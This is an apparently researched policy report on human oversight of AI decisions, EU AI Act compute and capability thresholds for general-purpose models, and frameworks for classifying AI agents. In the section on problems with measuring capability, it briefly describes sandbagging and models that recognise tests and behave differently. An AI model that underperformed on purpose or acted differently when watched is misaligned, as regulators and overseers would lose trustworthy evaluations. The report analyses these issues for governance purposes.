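Whether people and AI together did better than either alone depended heavily on which was better to begin with. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI.

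The AI in these experiments was far weaker than current systems. The hotel result may be more relevant today, because software now outperforms its reviewers at more tasks. But the experiments mostly measured overall performance, and an overseer who stops the few most harmful errors may be worth some loss of accuracy.

Showing people explanations or confidence levels made no significant difference on average. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analysed the same research in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* and found that only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which people learned the right answer after each case. When people got explanations without this feedback, they did clearly worse with AI than the better of the person or the AI alone. When they got both, they tended to do better, though the estimate was uncertain. None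 of the experiments varied feedback directly, so something else about them could explain the difference.

If explanations need feedback to be useful, hiring is hard to oversee, because an employer learns how its new staff perform but never how the rejected applicants would have done.

A large experiment on hiring and lending gives little reason for optimism about human oversight. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, trained two systems on data from 500 people whose effort and trustworthiness they had measured in a laboratory. They designed one system only for accuracy, which led it to favour men and Germans, and the other for fairness between genders and nationalities. Then 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose whom to hire or lend to, some with advice from one of the systems and some without.

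The professionals followed the discriminatory system as readily as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. The fair system reduced gender bias, but the professionals' own biases still affected their choices. In interviews, they generally put their employer's interests ahead of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the system.

One likely reason is that a reviewer sees one case at a time. A recommendation to hire a man over a woman may be reasonable, and the bias may be visible only across hundreds of such recommendations. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore want organisations to monitor combined outcomes as well as review individual decisions.

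*BiasLab* (2026) reports an even stronger effect from another experiment. People who got advice from a racially biased system chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. Without AI, they chose candidates from different groups at equal rates.

### Doctors before, during and after AI

An overseer who has the authority to override the AI also needs the skill to do so. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel. Across 1,443 examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of those done in the three months before the software arrived and 22.4% of those done in the three months after.

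That is a large drop, but the study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, and the two groups differed in some respects. The study also did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which affects how much they find.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period and 27.2% after it, a difference that could easily be chance. Less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software. After its removal, their rate was 36.3%, which was not significantly different from the starting rate once the researchers adjusted for differences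 such as patients' ages.

The two studies measured slightly different things, and the Norwegian results are compatible with a modest decline among experienced doctors. Loss of skill is therefore a plausible risk, but not a firmly established one. A hospital could check for it by scheduling some examinations without AI and comparing their detection rates from year to year.

The best evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to two procedures. In the usual procedure, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, AI determined whether one or two radiologists read it and helped them find suspicious areas.

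Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Both procedures cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Cancers that emerged between screenings were slightly less common in the AI group, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76, but that difference may be due to chance. The radiologists also had less reading to do.

The trial had no group in which AI worked alone, so it does not show how much the radiologists contributed. But it tested the whole procedure, including the radiologists, on real patients, and a regulator most needs to know how well it works as a whole. The AI also directed the radiologists' limited time to the mammograms that needed it most. The benefits agency could do the same by sending the 500 claims its software is least certain about to two reviewers, provided the software is uncertain about the claims it gets wrong.

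### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), surveyed 41 policies and argued that people cannot do what the policies expect of them, so the policies make faulty or controversial algorithms seem acceptable without fixing them. An agency that buys bad software can point to the employee who reviews it, and that employee may get the blame for an error that the vendor or the agency's managers could have prevented.

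A human in the loop is quickly becoming the default safeguard in US rules on government AI, according to *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026).

The driving and hiring experiments support Green's first claim, though the Swedish trial shows that it does not hold everywhere. The second claim is harder to test, because nobody can observe which systems an agency would have rejected if it could not have promised a human reviewer. The AI Act partly addresses this claim by requiring good data and accuracy as well as oversight, so a provider cannot lawfully use a reviewer to make up for careless training. An imperfect reviewer can also be worth having. The one at the benefits agency still corrects 35 errors a day that would otherwise affect claimants.

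The average effect of explanations in past experiments gives little support to some designers' claim that better interfaces would be enough to make oversight work. Hiding the score until the recruiter has formed an opinion seems sensible, but no interface can show a recruiter how a rejected applicant would have performed.

Green proposes institutional oversight, in which an agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would have a chance to review and approve that justification before the agency adopted the system. This addresses the second flaw, because the agency could no longer assume that a reviewer helps. The proposal suits governments better than private employers, because no public body has to approve employers' hiring software. A regulator could still demand the same evidence from employers.

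A third approach is to test the overseer along with the system, as the Swedish trial did. The provider would measure how many errors remain after typical users review the outputs, and how many correct outputs those users overturn. The deployer would repeat the test with its own staff and workload. One test is not enough, because overseers' behavior can change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back. These tests cost money, and people who know about a test may try harder. Even so, testing is probably the most useful reply to Green, because it can show that a particular arrangement fails before anyone depends on it.

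### When a human lowers the class

Several classifications treat a product more leniently because a person is involved, including the US exemption for clinical software, SAE Level 2 and the European coordination group's draft rule on depression software. Each relies on the person to catch enough of the product's mistakes, but none requires the maker to show that the person does.

The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI are stricter, because adding a reviewer does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class.

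A middle course would be to classify a product as if nobody supervised it, and lower the class only when the maker has evidence of how well people supervise it in practice. The benefits software would then count as making 50 errors a day until tests showed that reviewers reduce the number to 15. The evidence would apply only under the test conditions, such as a limit of 1,000 claims per reviewer per day.

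Requiring trials with real users would burden small companies, which may not be able to afford them. A maker also cannot control how each customer staffs the work. If regulators gave no credit for human review without a costly test, some makers might drop the review where the law allows. Regulators could limit the requirement to products whose errors can kill or seriously injure someone, or deprive them of work, income or liberty.

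Driver assistance would be a good place to start, because the test already exists. A carmaker could repeat the experiment by Victor and colleagues with ordinary customers who have used the feature for a month. If a quarter of them drove into the obstacle, the regulator would have good reason to stop treating the feature as supervised.

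## Classifying a general-purpose model by compute and capability

The classifications so far depend on the particular job a product is meant to do. The developer of a large language model cannot classify it this way, because customers may use the same model to draft letters, rank job applicants or summarise a patient's record. The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models that apply whatever product the model is used in. For example, a hiring tool can be a high-risk AI system under Article 6, while the company that trained the model inside it has separate duties.

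Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, though providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. If the model poses "systemic risk", the provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

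### The lower line

Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many kinds of product. The definition does not specify how many tasks are enough. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a list of tasks as unworkable and use training compute instead. A model is presumed to be general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single calculations, such as one addition or multiplication) and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

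The Commission chose this figure because it is the typical amount of compute used to train a model with a billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training. A working paper had suggested 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission says it raised the threshold because academic groups and non-profits had trained some of its earlier reference models only for research.

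Training compute depends on the amount of data as well as the number of parameters, so a smaller model can exceed the threshold when a larger one does not. In the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters used 7.5 × 10^22 operations, while one with 600 million parameters used 1.3 × 10^23 because its developer trained it on eleven times as much text.

The criterion is only indicative. A model trained with 10^24 operations to transcribe speech exceeds the compute threshold and produces text, but it is not general-purpose if it can do nothing else. In exceptional cases, a model below the threshold is general-purpose because it can do a wide range of things well. Most developers can rely on the compute figure instead of testing for generality, but a developer with an unusual model still has to apply the vague definition.

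### Systemic risk and Annex XIII

The stricter tier is nominally based on capability. Article 51 places a model in it if the model has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

The Commission can also designate a model that is below this line, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It must then consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which the law firm page Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces:

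- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the data set;
- the training compute, or the cost, time or energy that training took;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images;
- results on benchmarks, including how autonomous the model is and how well it learns new tasks;
- its reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users;
- the number of registered end-users.

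The annex does not weight these criteria. The first three overlap heavily, since compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by data. The last two do not concern capability, so the Commission could consider designating a fairly ordinary model because half of Europe's businesses rely on it.

### Rebutting the presumption

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10^25 threshold or learning that it will. Providers book their chips in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total training compute before the main training run begins. The notification must include the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the provider reached it.

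The provider can argue in the same notification that its model is an exception. The most promising argument is that the model will not match the most advanced ones, which the provider must support with evidence such as benchmark results or forecasts based on smaller versions. The Commission also considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold. It does not accept safeguards as a reason, such as the model's refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent. Those safeguards count later, as part of the provider's duty to reduce risk.

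The stricter duties apply while the Commission considers the provider's argument. If the Commission agrees, the duties end on the day it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. A provider whose model the Commission has designated under Annex XIII can request a reassessment after six months, but must give new reasons.

A provider that tries to rebut the presumption early has to describe a model that does not exist yet, while one that waits for test results has stronger evidence but must meet the duties in the meantime. The standard also changes over time, because the Commission does not tie "most advanced" to a fixed level of capability. A model could fail to rebut the presumption one year and succeed the next, after competitors have overtaken it.

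### Working out the compute

For most language models, developers can estimate training compute with a short formula:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter per token.

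| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Above 10^25? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |
| 70 billion | 24 trillion | 1.01 × 10^25 | Yes, barely |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes |

For sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula's result depends on which parameters are counted. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that its V3 model had 671 billion parameters, used 37 billion of them for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 10^25 if all the parameters are counted and 3.3 × 10^24 if only the active ones are. The Commission offers the formula only for some dense models, which use every parameter for each token. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends counting only the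 active parameters, which reflects the work the chips actually do.

A developer can also estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they achieve and the training time. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform close to 10^15 operations a second. If 10,000 of them run at 40% of that speed, they reach 10^25 operations in 29 days. Across 23 models, Erben and colleagues found that the two methods' estimates differed by an average factor of about 1.4.

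The Commission accepts either method if the estimate is accurate to within 30%. A provider that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 may therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25. This error matters little for a model far from the threshold, but some developers will presumably plan their training runs to finish just below it.

### What counts towards the total

For the lower threshold, the Commission counts only operations that directly contribute to updating the model's parameters. For the upper threshold, it counts nearly all operations that improved the model's capabilities before release.

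| Use of compute | Counts towards 10^25? |
| --- | --- |
| Main training run and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including examples the developer discards | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one | Yes |
| Training a "teacher" model that this one learns from | No |
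| Training a separate model to score answers | No |
| Safety tests and failed experiments | No |

Training a student model on text generated by a teacher model is called distillation. Suppose a developer uses a 400-billion-parameter teacher to generate 5 trillion tokens of text, then trains a 30-billion-parameter student on them. Training the student takes 9 × 10^23 operations. Generating the text takes 4 × 10^24, because the teacher processes each token but is not trained on it. The total is 4.9 × 10^24, about half the threshold. The 3.6 × 10^25 operations used to train the teacher do not count toward the threshold.

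If the developer generates four texts for every one it keeps, generating the text takes 1.6 × 10^25 operations, which puts the student above the threshold. If the developer then publishes all the text, none of that computation counts and the student's total falls to 9 × 10^23. The Commission makes this exception because public synthetic text is hard to distinguish from other text on the internet. Few companies would give their competitors such a valuable data set to avoid the rules, but a student's classification should hardly depend on whether the developer publishes the text.

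*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) reports that the Commission's draft guidelines favoured counting the compute used to train a teacher model towards the student model's total, and supports that position. The final rule excludes that compute. This makes the rule easier to follow, because a developer that learns from a competitor's model may not know how the competitor trained it, but it leaves out the main source of the student's ability.

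### The case for a compute filter, and against it

In *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024), Heim and Koessler defend compute as a first filter. Training compute correlates with capability and risk, a developer can estimate it before training, and outsiders can check it against records of chip use. They accept that it is an imperfect proxy. In their view, a model that crosses the threshold should get closer scrutiny, and the results should determine which safeguards it needs.

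Training cost also rises with compute, so the rules mostly apply to companies that can afford to comply. Erben and colleagues give a 2024 estimate of about $7 million for training with 10^25 operations. Heim co-wrote that study too, so its support for compute thresholds is not independent.

Sara Hooker (2024), who then led a research lab at the AI company Cohere, argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. Smaller models often outperform larger ones, and better data and training methods can replace compute. She also objects that legislators gave no clear scientific reason for the compute thresholds they chose, and that a fixed threshold soon becomes outdated.

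DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, is good evidence for Hooker's argument. DeepSeek built it from V3 with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that this later training took about 20% of the compute, compared with their own rough figure of 1% for fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3 405B. By that estimate, R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, less than half the threshold. Yet DeepSeek reported that R1 performed about as well on mathematics and coding tests as OpenAI's o1, then one of the most advanced models.

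DeepSeek also compared distillation with reinforcement learning on the same 32-billion-parameter base model. The model solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 US mathematics competition after learning from R1's answers, and 47% after large-scale reinforcement learning instead. Learning from a capable teacher helped more than the extra training, but the Commission does not count the compute used to train the teacher.

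Compute spent at run time, while a model answers a question, does not count toward the threshold either. In December 2024 ARC Prize, a foundation that runs reasoning tests, tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 at two compute settings. The same trained model scored 75.7% at the lower setting and 87.5% with about 172 times as much compute. Erben and colleagues consider run-time compute a matter for the companies that use the model. Excluding it is reasonable for a threshold that has to work before release, but two models with the same training compute may then differ greatly in what they can do for a customer with a large budget.

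Even the largest developers no longer rely only on more training compute to improve their models. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 had used less training compute than the earlier and weaker GPT-4.5. Both models still used well over 10^25 floating-point operations, so the compute threshold would have covered both.

This evidence supports Hooker's view of the relationship between compute and capability, and Heim and Koessler's more modest use of compute as a filter. A model far above the threshold probably deserves a closer look, but falling below it is weak evidence that a model is harmless. Erben and colleagues reply to Hooker that the Commission can designate smaller models under Article 51(1)(b). This answers the objection only if the Commission has the staff and tests to find those models, because their providers have no duty to report them.

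### Whether the threshold has changed

The threshold is still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* page, and there appears to be no later amendment. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act. Recital 111 of the Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, calls for adjusting it as algorithms and hardware improve.

Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to lighten the burden on their own companies. The Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were expected to exceed the threshold within months,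 according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

The threshold dates from 2023. Erben and colleagues report that the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. If that pace has continued, the largest training runs now use 64 to 125 times as much compute as they did three years ago. They recommend reviewing the threshold twice a year and raising it to 10^26 so that regulators can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The 400-billion-parameter model in the table would fall below the new threshold.

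Whether that is an improvement depends on the threshold's purpose. If regulators want early warning of new abilities, they should raise it as the leading developers spend more. If they want to catch every model that could, say, help an amateur make a biological weapon, they should lower it, because better methods keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires. The Act's definition refers to the most advanced models, which favours raising the threshold. But a dangerous ability remains dangerous after a competitor releases a stronger model, unless society has developed defences in the meantime.

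The issue has become more pressing since the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later.

### Problems with measuring capability

Regulators could avoid the weaknesses of compute by testing what models can do. Article 51 already provides for benchmarks, but a score depends on both the model and how the tester runs the test.

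For example, if a law put models that score above 80% in a stricter class, o3's class would depend on which of ARC Prize's two test settings was used. The cheaper setting is closer to ordinary use, but the expensive one better shows what the model can do for a determined user, which matters more for risk. Erben and colleagues point out that results also vary with how the tester phrases the prompt.

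Scores also become outdated quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, scored about 5% on the test that o3 took that December. A legislator who had chosen a 50% threshold in spring 2024 might have expected it to last for years. As scores approach 100%, a test can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one, so ARC Prize has written harder tests. Its ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, is a set of game-like environments whose rules the player must work out. At launch, humans could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%, although models have improved greatly since.

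It is particularly hard to show that a model lacks an ability. If a model fails all 100 attempts at a dangerous task, its true success rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, someone who made 100 attempts and could recognise a correct answer would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Someone else might also raise the rate with a better prompt or additional tools that the tester did not try.

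Developers usually want high scores on capability tests for their advertising, but a provider trying to stay out of the stricter class wants low ones. It could choose weak prompts or train the model to do badly on particular questions, a practice called sandbagging. Models can also sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, so a low score may reflect the test situation even when the provider is honest. Compute is harder to disguise because the use of chips and electricity leaves records outside the model.

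### Capability thresholds in company frameworks

Several developers have written capability thresholds into their safety policies. The policies usually describe a kind of harm that a model could make easier, and the safeguards the company must have in place by the time a model reaches the threshold.

In its 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI calls a model's biological capability "High" if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels" and uses tests to detect when a model is approaching one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has linked stronger security and restrictions on use to similar thresholds.

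Companies have sometimes applied the stricter safeguards without establishing that a model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic did so for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. This is a sensible way to handle weak tests. Like the Act's presumption, it puts the burden of proof on the developer, but for a specific danger.

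These thresholds describe harm much more directly than the 10^25 compute threshold does. Their main weakness is that each company writes its own, runs most of the tests and can revise the policy. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, makes such policies part of the regulatory system. It is voluntary, but providers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter, for models with systemic risk, singles out four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, the provider must define measurable tiers of risk based on capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The provider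 must also try to draw out the model's full abilities in tests and guard against sandbagging.

Providers submit their safety framework and a report on each model to the European Commission. The AI Office can therefore compare what companies consider acceptable, although the companies still choose where most tiers begin.

Under this arrangement, compute usually determines whether a provider must examine its model closely, and measured capability determines which safeguards the model needs. This is close to what Heim and Koessler recommended. A model like R1 would still not reach the second stage unless the Commission designated it, even if tests would have shown it to be dangerous.

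### One score for general ability

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, has published six studies by outside experts on how to classify these models. Besides the study of compute, they include *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* and *A Proposal to Identify High Impact Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*. The studies present their authors' views, not the Commission's.

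Erben and colleagues describe a way to combine many benchmarks into a single score. Models that do well in mathematics also tend to do well in coding, and principal component analysis, a statistical method, uses such patterns to find the test weights that best capture the differences between models. The weighted total serves as a measure of general ability. A provider would find it harder to manipulate a set of tests than a single one, and regulators could replace a test once models had mastered it.

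A model can have a lower combined score than another and still be more dangerous in one field. Suppose one model scores 60 on each of ten tests, while another scores 95 in virology and 50 on the other nine. With equal weights, the first has a combined score of 60 and the second 54.5, although the second may be much more useful to someone who wants to make a virus. Regulators would need a separate threshold for virology, as the company frameworks have for biological weapons.

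An average also doesn't measure generality. One way to measure it would be to count the fields in which a model reaches a set level. If the level is 55, the first model passes in ten fields and the second in one. Such a count would fit Article 3(63) better than the criterion of 10^23 operations, since the definition is about the range of tasks a model can perform. The Commission has left open whether it will use benchmarks to assess generality, and wants any new criterion to be reasonably easy for small developers to apply.

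Regulators are unlikely to have an official capability score soon. The Commission "de-prioritised" systemic-risk criteria for 2026, according to LexisNexis. Until it adopts such criteria, a provider that wants to rebut the presumption has to choose its own benchmarks and persuade the Commission that they are the right ones.

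## Classifying agents and products built on a general-purpose model

The EU AI Act classifies many systems by their intended purpose. A company that sells credit-scoring software knows what its customers will do with it, but the provider of a general-purpose AI system, a finished product that can serve many purposes, may specify "anything" or nothing in particular. For example, a company that sells an assistant "for all your work" doesn't know how it will be used, because customers choose a use each time they type a request.

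### When the provider names no particular use

Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines on high-risk systems covers systems that providers present as broadly applicable. If the provider does not consistently limit the system's use or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission treats those uses as part of the intended purpose, which makes the system high-risk. This applies in particular when the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do.

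For example, a vendor might advertise an office assistant that "handles any task". The manual never mentions hiring, but the assistant can rank a folder of CVs, and some employers will obviously ask it to. Under paragraph 12, the assistant is high-risk. Forbidding this use in the terms of service will not change that classification if a video on the vendor's website shows a manager using the assistant to choose between two candidates. A vendor that wants to exclude hiring would also be wise to make the assistant decline to rank applicants, although paragraph 12 does not explicitly require this.

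The rule gives vendors a good reason to decide what their products are for, but its legal basis is open to challenge. The Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose, while the Commission treats foreseeability as a sign that a use falls within it. A vendor could argue that ranking applicants is at most a foreseeable misuse of a product it never offered for hiring. The Commission could reply that "any task" includes ranking applicants. That reply is convincing in this case, but less so if the vendor sells a blank text box and makes few claims about it.

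The law firm William Fry advises providers of "copilots", assistants built into office software, that excluding high-risk uses by contract will not protect them without "coherent operational substance". Secure Privacy expects authorities to start from the Commission's interpretation, so it advises providers that depart from it to document their reasons. Both are interpreting a draft that no authority has yet applied.

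If the provider genuinely excludes ranking job applicants, an employer that uses the assistant for this anyway can take on the provider's duties. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how to divide responsibility in such cases.

### Agents that work together

*AI Agents Under EU Law* classifies an AI agent as an AI system, not a model. A company that builds an agent on another developer's general-purpose model therefore has its own duties, which are much heavier if the agent is high-risk. The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, also analysed agents under the rules for both models and systems in a 2025 report.

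A company might try to avoid the high-risk class by dividing the work among several agents. One agent collects job applications, another extracts qualifications, a third compares them with the vacancy and a fourth writes the invitations. Some of these agents would look harmless by themselves, but the European Commission would treat all four as a single system, because it explicitly extends its rule on linked parts to agents that coordinate their actions.

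The law firm Freshfields says the exception for separable parts covers only strictly procedural or preparatory work that does not contribute to the high-risk purpose. Another firm, Hogan Lovells, thinks some separable parts could qualify, particularly if companies put them into service independently. An agent that only reserves meeting rooms after a recruiter has chosen the candidates could probably stay outside the high-risk class.

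The rule is harder to apply when agents find each other while they are running. An office agent might look up a background-checking agent in an online directory, send it a job candidate's name and use the result in a recommendation. The companies that supply the two agents did not design that combination or describe its purpose. The employer whose request led to it is perhaps the most plausible party to bear the provider's duties, but it may not know that a second agent took part.

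### One model in four products

Suppose a developer licenses one general-purpose model, which accepts text and images, to four companies. The developer's duties for the model stay the same, but the four products fall into very different classes.

| Product and its job | Class | A change that would move it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robot arm: the model decides how to grip and pack items, while a laser scanner protects people | Machinery Regulation: probably unlisted, so the manufacturer assesses it | The model also triggers the safety stop: notified body if frozen models count as self-evolving |
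| Car: the model steers and controls speed on motorways, while the driver watches the road | SAE Level 2 | The manual lets the driver look away until the car requests a takeover: Level 3, if the feature can detect its limits and warn in time |
| Hospital assistant: the model recommends treatments to doctors | EU: medical device in class IIa or higher, and high-risk AI; US: exempt if it meets all four criteria | It only books appointments: not a medical device |
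| Office agent: the vendor offers it for any task | EU AI Act: high-risk under paragraph 12 | The vendor consistently excludes every high-risk use: not high-risk |

An engineer could not predict any of these classes by examining only the model. The robot's class depends on whether people rely on the model for protection, and the car's class depends on what the driver has to do. The hospital assistant's class depends on whether its job is medical, and the office agent's class depends on what its vendor tells customers.

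Several regimes can also classify the same product. The European Commission gives lane assistance as an example of a safety component under the AI Act, even if the provider offers it to improve the user experience, because unexpected steering could cause a collision. The car's motorway feature could therefore be high-risk AI as well as SAE Level 2. The high-risk classification would have little direct effect, because car law, like machinery law, is in Section B of the Act's Annex I.

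None of the tests in the table directly measures how much damage the office agent could do with its tools. An agent that can only rank applicants for two internships is high-risk, while one that can pay €50,000 invoices and delete the customer database is not, provided the vendor excludes the listed uses. This is defensible because Annex III focuses on sensitive uses, many of which affect people's rights. But a company that relied on the class alone would supervise the internship agent more closely than the one that could do more damage with its tools.

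### Scales for agents

Researchers have proposed grading agents directly. *Levels of AGI* (2023), an early attempt by Morris and colleagues, graded progress towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. It compared a system's performance with that of skilled adults, requiring the 90th percentile for an "Expert" grade, and assessed the range of tasks the system could do separately. It rated the leading chatbots of the time "Emerging", the lowest grade for AI. That rating is long out of date, but later scales still separate a system's ability from its autonomy, as the paper did.

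*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. The paper illustrates five levels of autonomy using the same model, the same tools and the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

| User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
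| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Operator | Suggests searches and summarises reports on request | Plan the work and invoke or approve each action |
| 2. Collaborator | Shares the planning and research with the user | Edit its work or take over at any point |
| 3. Consultant | Plans and does most of the work, asking for expertise and preferences | Pause it and request changes |
| 4. Approver | Works alone until it is stuck or needs consent for a consequential step | Approve or reject that step |
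| 5. Observer | Researches and writes the whole report | Read its log or switch it off |

The roles are easy to understand, but their names can mislead. At level 3 of this scale the user is the consultant, but Morris and colleagues' autonomy scale has a level where the AI is the consultant, as *Defining AI Agents* shows. A contract that calls for a "consultant-level agent" could therefore mean either arrangement.

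Feng and colleagues distinguish an agent's autonomy from its agency, which is the capacity to form an intention and act on it. Agency depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that runs thousands of calculations in the background has high autonomy but low agency if its only tool is a calculator. One that can browse the web, run code and edit files has more agency, even if it often asks for feedback.

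They propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent can operate with a particular model, tools and environment. The developer would submit evidence and a working copy of the agent, and the body would run its own tests. This would address a weakness of the SAE levels, which manufacturers assign to their own features. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for agents that organisations build for internal use, has adopted the five levels and calls for stricter governance at the higher ones.

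The certifying body would need a way to measure autonomy. Feng and colleagues suggest running the agent without help first, then adding more user involvement in each round until it reaches a target score. The least involvement it needs determines its autonomy level. An agent that waits for permission would correctly fail the round without a user. But a reckless agent that never asks permission and gets most tasks wrong would also fail that round, and could get a lower level than a competent agent. A regulator should therefore record what an agent does without permission as well as what it gets right.

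*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades agents from 0 to 5 on each of four dimensions. Autonomy is the ability to act without external direction, and efficacy is the ability to affect the environment. Goal complexity is the ability to break down a goal and balance its parts, and generality is the range of tasks the agent can do.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
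| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same autonomy score, although the worst AlphaGo could do was lose a game. A regulator who had only that score would supervise them equally. All four scores, including autonomy, describe the systems better, and they can change when a company gives the same model new tools.

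Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy scale combines the strength of an agent's effects with the type of environment, which can be simulated, "mediated" (people have to carry out the agent's suggestions) or physical. An agent scores 3 if it has limited powers in a physical environment or intermediate powers in a mediated one. An office agent that transfers money fits none of the three types well, because it moves no physical object and nobody has to act on its output. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that the scale needs refinement, and direct action online seems the most urgent addition.

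### What cars have that agents lack

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted their autonomy scale from the SAE levels, but those levels work partly because driving is a fairly well-defined job. A car feature's level depends on who performs the dynamic driving task, while an agent's task may change with every request. The same agent might fix a typing error and then move a company's payroll to new software. Assigning one level to both tasks would give the user little information about what to check.

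Agents also usually have no stated operational design domain, such as the dry motorways to which a car feature might be limited. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's level 4 agent can perform all tasks "in certain circumstances", but someone has to specify those circumstances. For an office agent, they might be a list of websites, a spending limit and the folders it may change.

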